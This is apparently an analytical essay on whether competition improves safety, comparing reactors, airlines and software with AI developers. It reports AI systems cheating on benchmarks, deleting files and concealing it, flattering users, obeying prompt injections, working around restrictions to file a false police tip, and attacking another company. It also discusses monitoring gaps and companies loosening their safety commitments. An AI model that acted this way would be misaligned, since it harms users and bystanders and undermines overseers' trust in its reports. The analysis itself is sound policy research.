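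*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared how safety records changed at the sold and unsold reactors, using a method called difference-in-differences to remove any trend that affected all reactors. After the sales, the sold reactors had fewer fires, fewer unplanned changes in power and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. Such events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and Hausman concludes only that safety was "if anything" better at the competitive plants. The sold reactors also ran more of the time. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that the sales increased generation by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

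Hausman thinks that the cost of shutdowns explains the improvement. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so it earns a large operating profit whenever it is on. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor's electricity sells for $20 per megawatt-hour more than its running costs. A day's shutdown then costs its owner 1,000 × 24 × $20 = $480,000, before any repairs. A utility whose regulated prices cover its costs loses much less from a shutdown, so its managers have less reason to prevent one.

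If Hausman is right, the reactors became safer because the faults that endanger the public also interrupt production, and competition made interruptions expensive. Customers had almost nothing to do with it, since they don't know which reactor produced their electricity and can't switch away from a careless one. The owner of a plant that was about to close could lose the incentive to prevent these faults, because there would be no future profits to protect.

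Airlines lose money from accidents too, but their safety record is harder to interpret. The United States stopped controlling fares and routes after 1978. Rose explains in a review of airline safety that before then, the government suppressed price competition and airlines competed on service instead. Critics worried that safety would suffer once airlines had to offer low fares. According to McKenzie's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, one of these critics, Paul Stephen Dempsey, wrote in 1990 that safety had already suffered.

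Airline accident rates kept falling after deregulation, which weakens the critics' case. But aircraft and air traffic control were also improving, and the rates might have fallen even faster without the new pressure to cut costs.

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) used data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 to test whether airlines have more accidents after a bad financial year. Rose adjusted for how many flights each airline made, how long they were, how experienced the airline was and whether it flew in Alaska, where the weather is harsh. Airlines with lower profits had more accidents, and the link was clearest among the smaller ones. Accidents were still very rare, at about three per million departures in the 1980s.

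Competition could therefore make flying more dangerous by driving airlines into financial trouble. But Rose did not treat this as an argument against deregulation. Judging deregulation would also require knowing how much it had reduced profits, and whether airlines had previously spent too much or too little on safety.

A later study found a more complicated link between profits and safety. The 133 American airlines it covered from 1990 to 2007 were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. For every 10% by which an airline missed or exceeded its profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely. Managers close to a target, even at a healthy company, may save a little on safety to reach it, perhaps without realizing it.

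Passengers care a great deal about safety but have little means of comparing airlines. Savage, a transport economist, points out that airlines rarely compete openly on safety and that mainstream airlines differ little in safety. Savage attributes this to market failures, since companies would otherwise have good reason to offer different levels of safety. It is therefore hard to credit the industry's safety record to passengers choosing the safest airline.

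### Regulation, liability and investigation in the background

Some of the most encouraging results come from industries that governments watch closely. Both groups of reactors in Hausman's comparison had the same regulator, which could shut down an unsafe plant. That power partly explains the result, because a fault costs the owner much more if the regulator keeps the reactor closed until it is fixed. Hausman writes that the result might not hold if safety rules became less strict.

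Airlines also have to meet federal safety standards. Rose notes that market incentives alone determine how much an airline spends on safety only if it would choose to exceed those standards. Insurers and employees watch airlines too, and can demand higher premiums or wages from a dangerous one. Crashes are almost impossible to conceal, and government investigators publish their causes, so airlines can learn from each other's accidents.

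Software companies have had much less regulation, and their licenses usually disclaim responsibility for damage. This makes patching the best evidence that competition can help without a strong regulator. But the market had help from people who collected and published information about flaws. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2005), in *An Empirical Analysis of Vendor Response to Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, found that when a flaw was published immediately, vendors released the patch almost 29 days sooner. A later version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, used data from two organizations that collected reports of flaws and also found that disclosure speeds up patches.

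Having a regulator is not enough to stop competition from weakening safety checks. New York inspected its garages nearly 7,000 times in 2010, sometimes undercover, and revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109. Yet competition still made garages more lenient in the years Bennett and colleagues studied. A test that was harder to fake worked better than the threat of punishment. The same garages, with the same rivals, were more lenient with older cars but not with cars that took the harder-to-fake test.

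That comparison is unusual because it shows how the effect of competition changes when the rules change. Hausman could compare reactors with and without competition, but all of them had a regulator. The study of government debt provides some further evidence, since it found that pressure from regulators weakened the agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to gain business.

These studies provide little evidence about liability. Reactor owners have limited liability for a catastrophic accident, which is one reason Hausman considers strict regulation necessary. The studies of the other industries did not compare places where companies had to pay for harm with places where they didn't.

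### When competition helped

The cases differ in what customers could see and in who suffered when something went wrong:

| Case | What paying customers could judge | Who bore most of the harm | Result of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | Whether their car passed | People breathing the air | More dirty cars passed |
| Company bond ratings | Whether their rating was favorable | Investors | Higher and less accurate ratings, though this is disputed |
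| English hospitals in the 1990s | Price and waiting times, but not death rates | Patients | Shorter waits and more deaths after heart attacks |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Quality, imperfectly, at a fixed price | Patients | Fewer deaths, though critics dispute the cause |
| Software patches | Who had fixed a known flaw | Mostly the software's users | Faster patches when rivals shared a flaw, but slower ones in less concentrated browser markets |
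| Nuclear reactors | Nothing about safety | Owners in a shutdown, the public in a disaster | Fewer recorded unsafe events |
| Airlines | Very little about safety | Passengers and crew | No visible rise in accidents, but more of them at less profitable airlines |

In every case where researchers found a clear effect, competition made companies work harder at whatever earned them money. Garages became more lenient, and nuclear plant operators tried harder to keep their reactors running without interruption. Safety improved when the work that earned money also prevented accidents.

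Competition therefore does not always reduce safety when the people at risk are outsiders. A reactor can injure far more bystanders than a garage can, but the recorded safety of reactors improved because small faults cost their owners money. Competition does not always protect customers either. In the 1990s, patients died of something that nobody buying their care could see.

Seven cases are too few to establish a general rule. Researchers study industries that keep good records, and good records also make faults easier to find and correct. An industry that kept its failures secret would be more dangerous and less likely to appear in the table.

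### Would AI follow the same pattern?

Customers can judge some qualities of an AI product as easily as a hospital's waiting time. A programmer, for example, notices when an AI agent breaks the code it was supposed to repair. A hidden tendency to deceive is more like a hospital's death rate in the 1990s, which buyers could not see. The hospital evidence suggests that if developers compete on price and speed while buyers can't judge such faults, safety could get worse even as the qualities buyers can see improve.

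Published tests could help if developers can't easily game them. In New York, more competition among mechanics produced more fraud where they could fake a test result, and made no difference where they couldn't. Since AI models can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, a dangerous model might pass without its developer intending to cheat.

Verdon and Depp expect independent auditors to check AI systems. The garages and rating agencies in the emissions and rating cases were also inspectors, and both faced pressure to please the people they inspected. If developers can choose and pay their own auditors, and many auditors want the work, the auditors may compete to be the least demanding. Buyers or insurers could pay them instead, much like the arrangement for stock analysts. A public body could also assign auditors to developers, so that strict auditors would not lose business.

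Who suffers from a fault depends on how people use the AI system. A company whose AI agent deletes its files is much like a customer with insecure software, and it will want the fault fixed quickly. Someone who asks a model for help with fraud is more like the owner of a polluting car, because they want the developer to be lenient and the leniency harms a stranger. If one developer refuses, that customer may go to another. Competition could therefore make the same model more reliable for businesses and more useful to criminals.

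AI also produces many small failures that people can learn from. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that the AI Incident Database has recorded more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Airlines make good use of such warnings. In the 1980s they reported 87 hazardous incidents per million departures, about 29 for every accident, and each gave them a chance to correct a problem before anyone died.

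Learning from failures requires access to the evidence. Crash investigators can take charge of the wreckage, but OpenAI gave the ExploitGym investigators only limited access. Learning from small failures also helps prevent large ones only if the two are alike. Hausman assumes that a reactor with fewer fires and unplanned power changes is also less likely to have a disaster. That is plausible for a machine whose parts wear out, but less certain for an AI system that might behave well while people can correct it and badly once they can't.

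Even with reactors, catastrophes are too rare for the accident record to show a doubling of the risk. Suppose each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe every year, and competition doubles it. Over ten years, 50 reactors would have about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe at the lower risk and about a 90% chance at the higher one, so most likely there would be no catastrophe in either case. A good safety record at a handful of AI companies over a few years would be even weaker evidence about a rare catastrophe.

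Failures in all of these industries were also recoverable. Software companies released patches, airlines changed their procedures after crashes, and the nuclear industry continued after Chernobyl. None of these industries has had a failure that killed everyone or permanently took away human control, so their records can't show whether competition would prevent such a failure or make one more likely.

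## Do customers reward safer AI?

In the older industries, companies that faced competition worked harder at whatever earned them money. Safety will earn money for AI developers only if customers can tell which models are safer, care enough to choose them, and have a safer model to switch to. These conditions hold much more for some faults than for others.

### What customers can see

Customers notice many faults on their own. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts and sorts them with an AI classifier. About 43% concern overeager agents and 17% concern destructive actions. Only 1.2% concern tampering with tests, and 0.4% concern hidden backdoors. Nobody has verified the complaints. Users can complain only about what they notice, so the low figures could mean that agents rarely do these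 things or that users rarely catch them.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes five cases in which an agent hid what it had done in ways that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents in the collection managed to disable monitoring or erase their logs, so anyone who routinely checked the logs could have caught them, though a customer who looked only at the finished work might have missed them.

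Independent tests can reveal some of what customers miss. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026, to publish how models perform on 17 safety benchmarks. One of them measures reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies whatever is scoring its work without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

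Gray Swan has tested 20 models for cheating. These are eight of them:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

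The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance, but the order near the top is less certain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. A model could score 0.8% by cheating in one of five runs of a single scenario and never in the other 24 scenarios.

These scores can vary widely between models from the same developer. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as its successor. Customers who wanted to avoid a cheating model would need to know which version they were buying.

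Customers would also need to know which danger worries them most. Google's newest models did best against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, reports that the chance of at least one of 15 different attacks succeeding was 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

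### What the scores leave out

A cheating rate measures how often an agent cheats, but not how much damage the cheating does. The main scores for chemical and biological misuse give the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra's score for chemical weapons is 1.4%. If every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. Gray Swan found that safeguards do weaken under sustained pressure.

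The tracker also leaves out the stronger models that developers have not released, and it does not examine how a company makes decisions about safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, tries to do that in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies with the help of an independent review panel. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of developers' safety policies, concluded that without more specific commitments or independent oversight, outsiders have only a limited basis for judging whether a company's practices are adequate.

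How much cheating an audit of AI models finds depends heavily on who does the audit and how. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) compared audits of Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. The US standards agency NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and another audit had found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. Kouremetis tested 22 models, checked every attempt individually and found cheating in 37.1% of the successful ones. The audits did not all count the same thing, but a customer who had read only NIST's would have thought the problem negligible.

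Britain's AI Security Institute uses an AI monitor to look for cheating, and treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests cheated. Asking the models is no substitute for monitoring, because when testers asked them about it afterwards, they said the cheating was wrong less than half the time.

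Like credit rating agencies, Gray Swan has a possible conflict of interest, because it both sells private evaluations to AI developers and ranks developers publicly. However, it pays for the public tests itself, and it published Nvidia's very poor score while working with Nvidia on 12 further benchmarks. These are good signs, but one bad score doesn't show that commercial interests never affect its rankings.

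### When users like the less safe model

A developer won't lose sales over even a visible fault if customers like it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version also fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

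OpenAI trains its models by rewarding responses that score well on several measures. For this update, it added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The update also did well in automated tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose not to delay the update because of those impressions, and released it based on the users' response.

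The company finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. It later called the release "the wrong call" and promised that such problems could block future launches.

OpenAI corrected this mistake within days, much faster than a regulator could have. But it had ignored a warning from its own staff because customers approved of the product. OpenAI says it watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, but it doesn't explain how much either contributed to the reversal. We therefore can't tell from its account whether it acted to keep customers or because it thought the model was harmful.

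Experiments suggest that users' approval of GPT-4o was part of a wider pattern. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first tested 11 models on requests for advice and descriptions of bad behavior. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When members of a Reddit forum had judged a post's writer to be in the wrong, the models still took the writer's side 51% of the time.

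In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their lives with an AI model. Those who talked to a sycophantic version came away 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to a disapproving one. They also rated the quality of its responses 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. People called the two versions objective about equally often, so many of them apparently couldn't tell when the model was sycophantic.

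The comparison exaggerates the choice that real customers face. An earlier version of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives the instructions for the disapproving model, which had to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people would enjoy talking to such a model. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral version, explaining that people often took neutral replies as approval.

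In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6%, well above the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. The other 45% chose the neutral or challenging AI, so a developer could also find plenty of customers for a less flattering model.

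### How much flattery people want

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that users don't always prefer more flattery. If they did, competing developers would supply ever more of it. The study's 1,500 participants faced decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away, and said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an ordinary AI model, some with one instructed to be more sycophantic, and some with nobody.

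The ordinary model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning, compared with 59 points for the more sycophantic model. Participants found the more sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again when their answer could affect which model they got, although that result is statistically weaker.

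These findings are consistent with Cheng and colleagues'. Cheng's sycophantic model endorsed users about as often as commercial models do, and people preferred it to a hostile one. Conlon and Schwardmann made a typical commercial model more flattering, and people liked it less. Users may want about as much agreement as they already get. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent their participants' opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, they found no clear sign that newer models were more sycophantic. So far, competition doesn't seem to have driven companies to make their models increasingly flattering.

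In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the level of flattery that users liked was mostly harmless. Talking to the ordinary model brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, apparently because its information outweighed its flattery. It also made people more accurate in tasks that had a correct answer. A quarrel with a friend is different, since there is no answer to check and the friend isn't in the conversation.

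### What businesses need

A business has stronger reasons to want an honest model than a person seeking sympathy does. If an agent deletes another team's file, the company has to pay someone to recreate it. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, told TechCrunch that anyone who offers an open-weight model to their employees will want to know that it behaves reasonably by default. He hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top", in which developers compete on safety as well as capability.

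But businesses may reward cheating by mistake, because it makes a model look more capable. In Kouremetis's test, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating raised some models' scores as much as fivefold. A company that bought the model with the highest pass rate might therefore get the model that is best at cheating. An audit corrects this by counting cheated passes as failures, which leaves developers with less to gain from a model that cheats.

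Business customers can also do some of the safety work themselves. When Kouremetis added strict instructions with a list of banned behaviors and a warning about consequences, the models' tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under some of the instructions than without them, so a customer would have to test whether the instructions work on the model it uses.

Some indirect evidence suggests that proof of safety has commercial value. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers independent findings to cite when they release a model. Developers have little reason to pay for such proof unless somebody wants to see it. But the page is a seller's advertisement, and it also mentions regulators and auditors, so the demand may come from them rather than from customers.

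Contracts would be better evidence. If businesses paid more for models that cheat less, or demanded compensation when agents exceeded their instructions, market discipline would be working as optimists expect. The tracker is too new to have affected many purchases. After it has run for a year, researchers could check whether models that drop in its rankings also lose business.

### Do customers leave after a failure?

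ChatGPT kept growing after the GPT-4o episode. It had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and Conlon and Schwardmann cite 900 million for February 2026. The episode clearly didn't drive most users away, but OpenAI may still have lost customers over it, and the totals don't show how many people would have used ChatGPT without the episode.

A considerable loss of users might not show up in figures like these. Growth from 500 to 900 million in a little under ten months is about 6% a month. If 3% of the initial 500 million users had left in disgust, two weeks of ordinary growth would have replaced those 15 million people.

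OpenAI could measure the effect more precisely than outsiders can. It already tests updates on small groups of users and records how much they use the product. By following those groups for several months, it could see whether people who got a flattering model eventually left more often than people who didn't. A test of a few days may favor the flattering model, since people can enjoy praise long before they discover that the advice was bad. Outsiders could compare an app that ran on a faulty model with similar apps that didn't.

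Leaving also helps only if customers have something better to switch to. Customers who dislike being flattered would have found much the same fault in all 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested. But a business that replaced Gemini 3.8 Flash with GPT-6.2 Astra could expect far less cheating, if Gray Swan's scenarios resemble the work the business does. Customers can therefore put more pressure on developers over cheating than over flattery.

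### A false tip in Philadelphia

Some of the people AI systems harm are not customers, so they cannot switch to a safer provider. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

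In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune and The Business Times. The police learned of it about two months later and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam. A more convincing one might have led detectives to an innocent person.

The police had not chosen to use Claude, so they could not respond by switching to a competitor. No customer was using it either, because the incidents happened while Anthropic was testing its models or using them internally, as with OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed the incidents and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, so a developer may respond to such harm for reasons other than customer pressure. But the police depended on Anthropic to find the problem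 and tell them.

Flattery that satisfies the customer can also harm someone outside the conversation. In another part of their study, Cheng and colleagues had people imagine that they were in a dispute, read an AI's verdict and write to the other person. After a disapproving verdict, 75% of the letters contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

### The safety that customers will pay for

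Customers have good reason to pay for protection from faults that cost them money and that they or an independent tester can detect. An agent that breaks code, deletes files or obeys an attacker's hidden instructions damages the company that uses it. Customers can use public scores to compare developers on these faults, and the differences are large enough to make switching worthwhile. Developers can therefore expect to recover some of what they spend on this safety work, but customers may not pay for all of it.

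Honest advice is harder to sell. Some people want a model that challenges them, and few want constant flattery, but many will choose a model that is a little too agreeable. Competition gives developers a reason to provide it. A business that uses AI to check its plans has more to lose from false agreement than someone who wants comfort after an argument, so the same developer might sell a franker model to the business and a kinder one to the person seeking comfort.

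Customers have much less reason to pay for safeguards that protect strangers than for safeguards that protect themselves. Gray Swan publishes scores for both prompt injection and chemical weapons, but a company that deploys an agent benefits directly only from resistance to prompt injection. It gains almost nothing when the model refuses to help somebody else make a chemical weapon, and it may lose a little if the same safeguard blocks innocent chemistry questions. The company might still prefer a model with strong safeguards to avoid a scandal, but the people in most danger have no say in which model it buys.

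Legal liability could give customers a reason to care about some of these harms. If a company had to pay for the police time its AI agent wasted, it would look for an agent that didn't file false reports, and it would care more about the scores on cheating. A developer using its own model would face the same cost directly. Liability would do less to prevent a chemical attack, because the damage could cost far more than the company or the developer could pay.

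## How AI developers have behaved under competition

Customers pay for only part of the safety the public needs, so the rest depends on how developers act when they have close rivals. Frontier developers publish rules for when a model is too dangerous to train or release. Some of these rules mention competitors, and they are the most direct written evidence of how competition affects a company's safety decisions.

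### Rules that loosen when a rival is careless

Before April 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this rule and sets two levels for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level would make an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI may sell it once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at the "Critical" level would create an unprecedented danger and needs safeguards even during development.

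The new rule isn't clearly weaker than the old one. The old rule rated models by the risk that remained after safeguards, so a dangerous model with strong safeguards might have passed under either. The clause about competitors is more worrying. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".

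OpenAI would first have to confirm that the rival had done this. It could then relax its own safeguards only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The clause permits more when the rival is more careless. Suppose that a criminal makes one attempt with the rival's model and, if that fails, one with OpenAI's. If the rival's safeguards stop 60% of attempts and OpenAI's stop 99%, the criminal succeeds about 41% of the time. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards so that they stopped only 70%, the criminal would succeed 58% of the time, a meaningful increase that the framework should forbid. But if the rival's safeguards stopped only 5% of attempts, the same change would raise the criminal's chance from 95% to 96.5%, and OpenAI might reasonably call that negligible.

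If OpenAI applied the clause honestly, the clause would therefore matter only after a rival had already made most of the harm possible. But OpenAI's leaders would decide whether the conditions were met, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight from a board committee. If every developer had such a clause, the least careful one could also lead the others to lower their standards, since each would only have to be slightly more careful than that developer. Critics of the update, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, objected to the clause, Fortune (2025) reported.

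Anthropic has loosened a similar promise. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause training whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. By October 2024, a footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer was already creating a serious risk without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that such commitments made little sense if competitors were pressing ahead.

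This is some of the best documentary evidence for the pessimists, because a company that prides itself on caution named competition as its reason for weakening a rule. But competition is also a convenient excuse for dropping a burdensome promise, so the explanation could be incomplete. A company can also change its rules without becoming more reckless. Two months later, for example, Anthropic kept its strongest model off general sale.

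### Less time for each test

The Decoder noted that OpenAI's update came shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI gives an innocent explanation in its framework: newer methods let it improve its models with less training, so it releases them more often and needs automated tests that can keep up. It says experts investigate further when those tests aren't enough.

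A short review may be adequate for a small update. But automated tests find only what someone thought to measure, which is how the flattering version of GPT-4o passed testing that same month. Competition could also shorten testing without anyone deciding to take a risk. If a company switches from yearly to monthly model releases with the same number of testers, each model gets a twelfth of their time.

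The update also removed persuasion from the dangers that OpenAI tracks under the framework. OpenAI reasoned that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would address political manipulation by enforcing its terms of use and investigating misuse. OpenAI did not mention rivals in its reasoning, although having fewer tests to pass helps a company that wants to release models quickly.

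OpenAI's monitoring of its own models shows more clearly how much computing power safety work can take. Until the summer of 2026, the company concentrated on the training runs and internal uses it thought most dangerous, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it extended monitoring to all training and testing in which its more capable models could use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power the work needs. If a company used all its chips for such work, monitoring would stretch a year's work to more than 14 months.

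Monitoring uses chips, so it involves a safety tradeoff like the one in the racing models, and OpenAI did not monitor fully until something went wrong. A company with rivals close behind has a strong incentive to believe that its unmonitored work is harmless. But a monopolist would save the same chips by monitoring less, so the gap in monitoring may have been an ordinary misjudgment.

### The pauses of 2026

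OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026 after its models behaved alarmingly. In July, during internal use of a model trained for long tasks, it saw failures that its tests had not caught. It suspended access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

The Hugging Face attack led to a longer interruption. OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and then decided case by case what could resume. On August 7 it determined that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. When it announced this on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

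Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the delay may be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research. Outsiders have estimated only the cost of the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the attack, which experts told Fortune (2026) was probably between $4 million and $15 million.

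The pause also tested whether OpenAI would follow its own rules. If a model reaches the Critical level for hacking, the framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra under new security requirements, kept many other tasks paused, and began selling GPT-6 Astra in September. It may have met the rule by writing those requirements, but it decided for itself whether they were adequate.

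OpenAI then began revising the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the old version as dating largely from 2023, before models could hack on their own. The revision could make the emergency measures permanent or relax a rule just as it starts to constrain the company. So far, OpenAI has tightened its controls, and its August announcement did not invoke the clause about careless rivals.

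OpenAI may have paused to protect its reputation, since it was widely known that its agents had attacked another company, or out of conviction, since it says its safeguards must stay ahead of its models. But it also had a more selfish reason. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the agents had compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure. As with a nuclear reactor that keeps shutting down, the fault that endangered outsiders also interrupted profitable work, so competition may have made OpenAI want to fix it quickly.

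The pause does not refute the racing models either, since they predict too little restraint rather than none. In Gan's model, labs accept a delay if it removes enough danger. A company that had just discovered that its AI models could escape their test environment might think two weeks of repairs worthwhile.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and Mythos Preview

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks. Both faults would have annoyed paying customers, so market discipline could plausibly explain the delay. OpenAI also lost little by waiting, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

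Politics may also have mattered. The news came on September 28, the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The same day, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI had reason to look responsible that week, but it could have published the article without giving up an October launch, so that motive is at most part of the explanation. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

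In April 2026, Anthropic instead gave only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, to use in securing their software. It cited the model's hacking ability as the reason for the limit. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use. By waiting, Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales.

In Armstrong's race, a developer with a larger lead can take more safety precautions without losing. The research group Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview well ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws in a review, so Anthropic's restraint may be better evidence of how leaders behave than of how companies behave with a rival right behind them. Restricting the model also protected Anthropic from blame for attacks and advertised the model's power. The decision may still have been sincere, but a company with no conviction might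 have done the same.

### How safety policies spread

Anthropic hopes for a "race to the top", in which developers compete to be safer and copy one another's precautions. OpenAI's framework contains direct evidence of copying. In its footnotes, OpenAI states that the reports it requires on models' abilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy, and that a framework from Meta helped inform its criteria for which dangers to track. A monopolist would have had nobody to copy, so this is a benefit of having several developers.

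But companies can copy loopholes as easily as precautions. Anthropic's safety policy had a footnote allowing weaker safeguards if rivals were careless, and a similar clause appeared in OpenAI's policy about six months later. OpenAI does not say where it got the idea, and two companies with the same worry could have written similar clauses independently. Still, anyone who measured progress by counting published safety policies would count both documents, despite these exceptions.

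Government rules now also explain part of the spread of safety policies. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI says its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. Once publishing a policy is mandatory for every developer, a published policy is no longer evidence that customers or rivals encouraged it. Policies adopted before these laws applied, such as Anthropic's in 2023, are better evidence of a voluntary race to the top.

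### Asking for a common rule

If developers are in a race to the bottom, they should want a rule that slows everyone. In its Charter, OpenAI expressed concern early on about a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a careful project with good values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The promise requires nothing of OpenAI until the company decides that a rival qualifies.

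In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing AI development. By late September it had more than 1,300 signers, according to Fudenberg and Koh. The signers work on this technology and have more to lose from a slowdown than most of the public, which makes their concern more credible. But they signed as individuals, so the letter doesn't show what their employers would do.

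That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for a slowdown so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman backed safety tests, independent auditors and shared standards, but said pacing did not mean stopping innovation and warned against concentrating power over AI.

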